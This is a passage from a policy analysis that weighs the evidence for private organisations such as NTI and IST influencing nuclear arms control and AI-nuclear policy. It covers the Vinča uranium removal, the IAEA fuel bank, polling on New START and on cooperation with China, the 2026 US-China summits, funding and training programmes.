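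The stations never measured a Soviet nuclear test, because the Soviet government made the Americans switch off their instruments when it resumed testing in February 1987. But the project showed that the Soviet government would let American scientists work near one of its most secret sites, which many people in Washington had thought impossible. It also gave supporters of a test ban in Congress a good answer to the argument that a ban could not be verified. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev that October.

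The group deserves most of the credit for the stations, since the two governments would not have set them up that year. It deserves less credit for the official measurements that followed in 1988. Gorbachev had already decided to open up, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, pushed the project through despite the Soviet military's reluctance. Leonid Brezhnev would probably not have accepted the same offer.

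NTI has proposed something similar, but to different governments. Its *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (September 2026) suggests that a small group of technically advanced countries without nuclear weapons improve the detection of very small nuclear tests. They could share prototype sensors and run blind exercises with ordinary explosives. President Trump has told the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, so it makes sense to approach governments that are more likely to listen.

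### Uranium from Vinča and a bank for nuclear fuel

NTI's clearest success was helping to remove 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80% from the Vinča research institute near Belgrade. The uranium contained about 38 kilograms of uranium-235, one and a half times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The American and Russian governments were willing to move it to Russia, but the Yugoslav authorities also wanted help with the institute's decaying spent fuel. American officials had no legal authority to spend nonproliferation money on that clean-up, so NTI promised $5 million for it. The uranium left for Russia on 22 August 2002.

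In this case it is fairly easy to say what would have happened without NTI, because everyone involved knew what the obstacle was. The governments already agreed, and NTI paid for the one thing they could not pay for themselves. Two years later the United States set up a worldwide programme for removing such material. NTI had campaigned for one, but so had many others after the attacks of September 2001.

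The fuel bank was more ambitious. A country that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and some governments say they need their own plants in case foreign suppliers cut them off. In September 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million, provided by the investor Warren Buffett, towards a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lost their supply. NTI made the offer on condition that governments added $100 million and the agency took the steps needed to set up the reserve within two years.

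Governments met the financial condition in 2009, after NTI extended the deadline. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the fuel arrived at its site in Kazakhstan in 2019, 13 years after the offer. The reserve would probably not exist without NTI, whose money attracted twice as much from governments. But no country appears to have used it, and Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. Supporters can argue that the reserve, like deposit insurance, reassures people even when no one draws on it, though an effect of this kind is almost impossible to measure.

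### The campaign to keep New START's limits

NTI has had far less success when a government did not want what it was offering. In January 2026, a month before New START expired, NTI and ReThink Media commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters. According to NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, 87% wanted the United States to accept Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for at least another year, including 86% of Republicans, and 91% wanted a new agreement that would keep or lower the limits.

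The treaty expired with nothing in its place. Such opinions probably carry so little weight because many voters would not vote on them. In the poll, 54% of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured a deal with Russia, but 41% of voters, and 53% of Republicans, said it would make no difference. A Republican president can safely ignore a view that most of his party's voters hold but will not vote on. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* adds that the public does not usually take part in nuclear decisions and is unfamiliar with the weapons.

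### The fail-safe review and the pledge on human control

The American fail-safe review is the best evidence so far that private organisations can influence how governments handle risks that involve AI. As a senator, Sam Nunn had pressed for a similar review, which the Pentagon carried out in the early 1990s. He and Ernest Moniz later called for a new one on behalf of NTI, and Congress then ordered it in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The case for NTI's influence is relatively strong because the proposal was specific and had few other prominent advocates.

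However, Nunn is also a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and members of Congress might have listened to him whatever organisation he belonged to. The order covered nuclear safety in general and was not mainly about AI. The findings are secret.

Private organisations have a weaker claim to credit for the pledge that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. It was China's first such statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials get used to the idea. But three years earlier, a commission created by Congress had recommended seeking this commitment from China, so the Biden administration did not need an outside organisation to suggest it.

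BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. The official AI talks did not resume until 2026.

### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Besides the incident channel, they set up a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces.

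Xi used the visit to call for AI to stay "always under human control" (DNA India, *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, as the leader, it had no reason to open up its AI to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). That position leaves room for hotlines and exchanges of views, but very little for limits or inspections.

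The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin at the Shenzhen meeting in November has four short points, on United Nations reform, supplies of petroleum products, international courts and nuclear war (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). None mentions AI. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Daryl Kimball welcomed the line on nuclear war but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

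VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the rule Bessent announced afterwards, on keeping humans involved in major military operations. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports alongside Bessent's, Xi said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. He may have meant the same thing, but the specific rule about military operations comes from an American official's summary, and even that did not single out nuclear weapons.

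The organisations can claim little credit for the results of either summit. So many people had proposed an incident channel that no single organisation can take credit for it, and the Rome appeal came only four months before a declaration on nuclear war that didn't mention AI.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war were still lacking. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," Liao said. Private specialists could do much of that work without anyone's permission, and it would be ready if either government wanted to make the Shenzhen understanding precise.

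### Whether AI and nuclear weapons are easier to handle together

Perry World House argued in November 2026 that agreement may be easier to reach on issues where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on either subject alone. Negotiators could use the momentum behind managing AI to reduce some nuclear risks. The centre wants to find measures that both Beijing and different kinds of leader in Washington would accept.

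Perry World House does not think an agreement on AI will be easy to reach. Governments would have to find common interests, convince each other that they would keep their promises, and get the agreement past opponents at home. They also like to keep their options open while a technology is new. The involvement of private companies makes agreements less certain too, but Perry World House sees an advantage in commercial AI because its testing methods and standards are already partly public. A treaty could refer to them more easily than to those of a secret weapons programme.

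The 2024 pledge supports the argument. At the time, official nuclear talks had stalled, and the two governments' only formal talks on AI were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. Yet both presidents could accept human control of nuclear weapons, an issue where the two subjects meet.

The events of 2026 suggest the opposite. The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an AI incident channel, and separately repeated an earlier statement about nuclear war, but put nothing in writing about AI in nuclear forces. The NPT conference also dropped its reference to human control. An agreement covering both subjects can face the obstacles to each, including China's dislike of nuclear talks and Trump's dislike of limits on AI.

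Perry World House itself notes that governments have found it easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles on its own, so the 2024 pledge may have succeeded because it required them to give up so little. A better test would be a measure that requires some sacrifice, such as telling the other side which parts of a warning system use AI. If the two governments accepted such a measure while refusing similar openness about their missiles or their commercial models, the argument would look much stronger.

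### Influence on AI companies

The evidence of influence on companies is even thinner. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes an exercise in July of that year that brought together technology companies and security specialists. A leader from a frontier AI laboratory said afterwards that the exercise "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". A former defence official said that ordinary military war games could not offer the same insights because people from industry rarely take part in them.

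If the statement about research is accurate, the one-day exercise may have achieved more than many reports. But IST does not name the person or the laboratory, or explain what changed. People also tend to overstate an event's value when they thank its hosts. The claim would be much more convincing if the laboratory publicly described what it had started or stopped doing.

NTI has regular contact with Anthropic and Google DeepMind through its biosecurity forum, and both companies restrict access to some of their models. The companies also face pressure from governments, customers and their own staff, so it is hard to tell how much NTI contributed to those restrictions.

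### Money

The MacArthur Foundation used to be the largest private funder of nuclear work. It gave around $15 million a year, by most estimates between a third and a half of all foundation money for the field. In 2021 it announced that it was leaving the field, and it made its last nuclear grants by 2023. It had aimed to reduce the world's stock of material usable in bombs, but an outside evaluation found no clear route from its grants to that goal.

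This was partly a judgement about influence, and it was more sceptical than the organisations' own annual reports. The test was also demanding, because a foundation that expects measurable results within several years will find few in a field where the fuel bank took 13 years and the main gain may be a war that does not happen. But the evaluators had looked at many grants together, which is better evidence than a few success stories.

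Donors worried about AI have filled part of the gap. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and funds work on extreme risks from AI, started a fund for nuclear weapons policy and hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Future of Life Institute has also paid for nuclear research. Carnegie, one of the field's oldest donors, gave $3.2 million in September 2025 for work on emerging technologies. That is about a fifth of what MacArthur used to give in a year.

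New money of this kind can disappear quickly. In 2022 the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX announced $15 million for Longview to pass on to projects in nuclear policy and other fields. The exchange went bankrupt that November.

Funding also affects what organisations work on. A group that needs money has a reason to put "AI" in its proposal, even if the most useful thing it could do is count warheads or guard uranium. A donor who cares mainly about superintelligence may have little interest in a treaty on fissile material. The risk that donors' priorities will shape an organisation's work is greatest for small organisations, because a large one such as NTI can draw on many donors.

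### Skills

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI experts understand the new technology but not nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts are not fully up to date on the latest AI. This limits private organisations' influence, because engineers and generals will soon stop listening to someone who lacks basic knowledge of their field, such as how a model works or what launch on warning is.

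IST runs the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training programme for mid-career professionals. Participants keep their jobs and attend an intensive technical week in the San Francisco Bay Area, then sessions where they apply what they learned to policy. The Carnegie Corporation funds the programme with a $400,000 grant, according to IST.

The choice of students is the most promising part. IST's *2026 Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Cohort* includes people from the Pentagon's Joint Staff, the Department of Homeland Security, NTI and the Y-12 complex, which makes uranium parts for American warheads. Some may one day help decide which AI tools a command centre buys. Training them could matter more than a report their superiors never read, as it did when Jill Hruby, a former NTI fellow who had already written a paper on AI, took charge of the country's nuclear security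 agency.

Murphy, who joined the first group in Silicon Valley, afterwards urged both professions to learn more about each other. The recommendation is sensible, but it comes from the organisation that runs the course, and a week is a short time to learn. Models change so fast that much of what the group saw in 2026 will be out of date within a year. The students will probably benefit for longer from learning how to question a supplier, such as by asking how often a tool fails on unfamiliar data. IST could measure this by giving them a flawed AI procurement plan before the course and another a year later, and comparing the faults they find with those found by applicants who did not get a place.

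### Access

Private analysts cannot find out which programs summarise intelligence for the president or how often those programs are wrong. Former officials can help a little because they know what questions to ask, but the law forbids them to publish secrets. Serving officials who take a course like IST's can bring ideas back to a classified office, but they cannot tell their teachers which ideas failed there, so the organisation running the course cannot learn from those failures.

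Private organisations can also work through legislators. The Federation of American Scientists had a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman at its roundtable. Congress can demand information that no private group could obtain, so an organisation that gives a committee good questions may achieve more than one that guesses at the answers. The public might never hear of the result, which would make even real influence very hard to prove.

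Companies can exclude outsiders more easily than governments can, since outsiders have few legal rights to information about an unreleased model. A company that invites nuclear specialists to an exercise can decide not to invite them again, so specialists who want to come back have a reason to keep their criticism mild.

### Independence

Funding for work on AI and nuclear weapons is small and concentrated. The Carnegie Corporation alone pays for IST's training programme and the Firebreaks project, and one of its programme officers, James McKeon, co-wrote the essay on verification. This is not improper, and few other foundations were willing to pay. But if the corporation lost interest or backed the wrong idea, much of the field would follow.

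Some donors also have strong views about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for the Washington roundtable, has campaigned to pause the development of the most powerful systems. The participants still preferred modest steps, which suggests that the funder did not dictate the conclusions. More findings like this, which a sponsor might not have wanted, would show independence better than a statement on a website.

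Independence from governments is a separate problem. A former energy secretary has served as NTI's chief executive, and a former secretary of the Army holds the post now. Such people can get a meeting at the Pentagon, but they may find it harder to argue that policies they helped run were dangerous.

### The poll on working with China

A week before Trump and Xi met in Washington, NTI and ReThink Media released another YouGov poll. NTI highlights the finding that 85% of registered voters support working with China to reduce AI risks. YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters on 10–14 September 2026, according to China Review News, a Hong Kong agency. Of these voters, 81% were worried that AI could cause a nuclear or biological disaster, and 79% thought that working with China on such threats was in the interest of American national security. Only 34% thought the United States should treat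 China as a rival in developing AI, including 46% of voters aged 65 and over and 15% of those under 30.

The 85% comes from a question that made voters choose whether the United States should manage AI's risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, or prioritise advancing AI as fast as possible. The first option combines two ideas, and hardly anyone opposes managing risks responsibly. A voter who wanted strict safety rules but distrusted China had no good answer and would probably have chosen the first option anyway. The question also did not mention that cooperation might have drawbacks.

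*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports on a survey of 2,000 people in which respondents strongly agreed that AI was a competition the country had to win.

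Such differences are too large to be due to chance, since NTI's January poll of the same size had a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. Americans seem to want both safety and a lead over China, and their answers depend on which of these pollsters ask them to risk.

Another poll supports part of NTI's finding. It was run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre with no stake in NTI's campaign. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A politician could reasonably conclude that talking to China about AI safety would be popular, but not that 85% of voters would accept a slower American AI industry in return.

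The poll also had no visible effect on the summit. The two governments agreed on a dialogue, but they had been planning the meeting for months, and Trump's remarks about brakes came twelve days after the poll closed.

### What would count as evidence of influence

An organisation that makes many proposals will see some of them adopted by chance. If governments adopted one in ten of the ideas in circulation regardless of who suggested them, a group with 20 proposals would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one adopted, even if it had no influence. Organisations should therefore state in advance which decision they hope to change and by when, and publish their failures along with their successes.

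The US-China incident channel is a good place to look for signs of private organisations' influence. Karson and Koh proposed that it carry only technical facts, exclude hostile acts by governments, and be run on the American side by a diplomat and an AI testing official. If the final rules contained all three features, that would probably not be a coincidence, whereas a general promise to "exchange information" could have come from anyone.

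The most convincing evidence that an outside organisation influenced a company would be a decision that cost the company money, such as delaying a model or refusing a military contract, together with internal documents showing that outside advice had changed the plan. Praise from a participant is much weaker evidence. Governments may take decades to release similar records, but former officials can say sooner what they read and whom they listened to. Interviewers should talk to those who rejected a proposal as well as those who adopted it, and question both before telling them which organisation is paying for the study.
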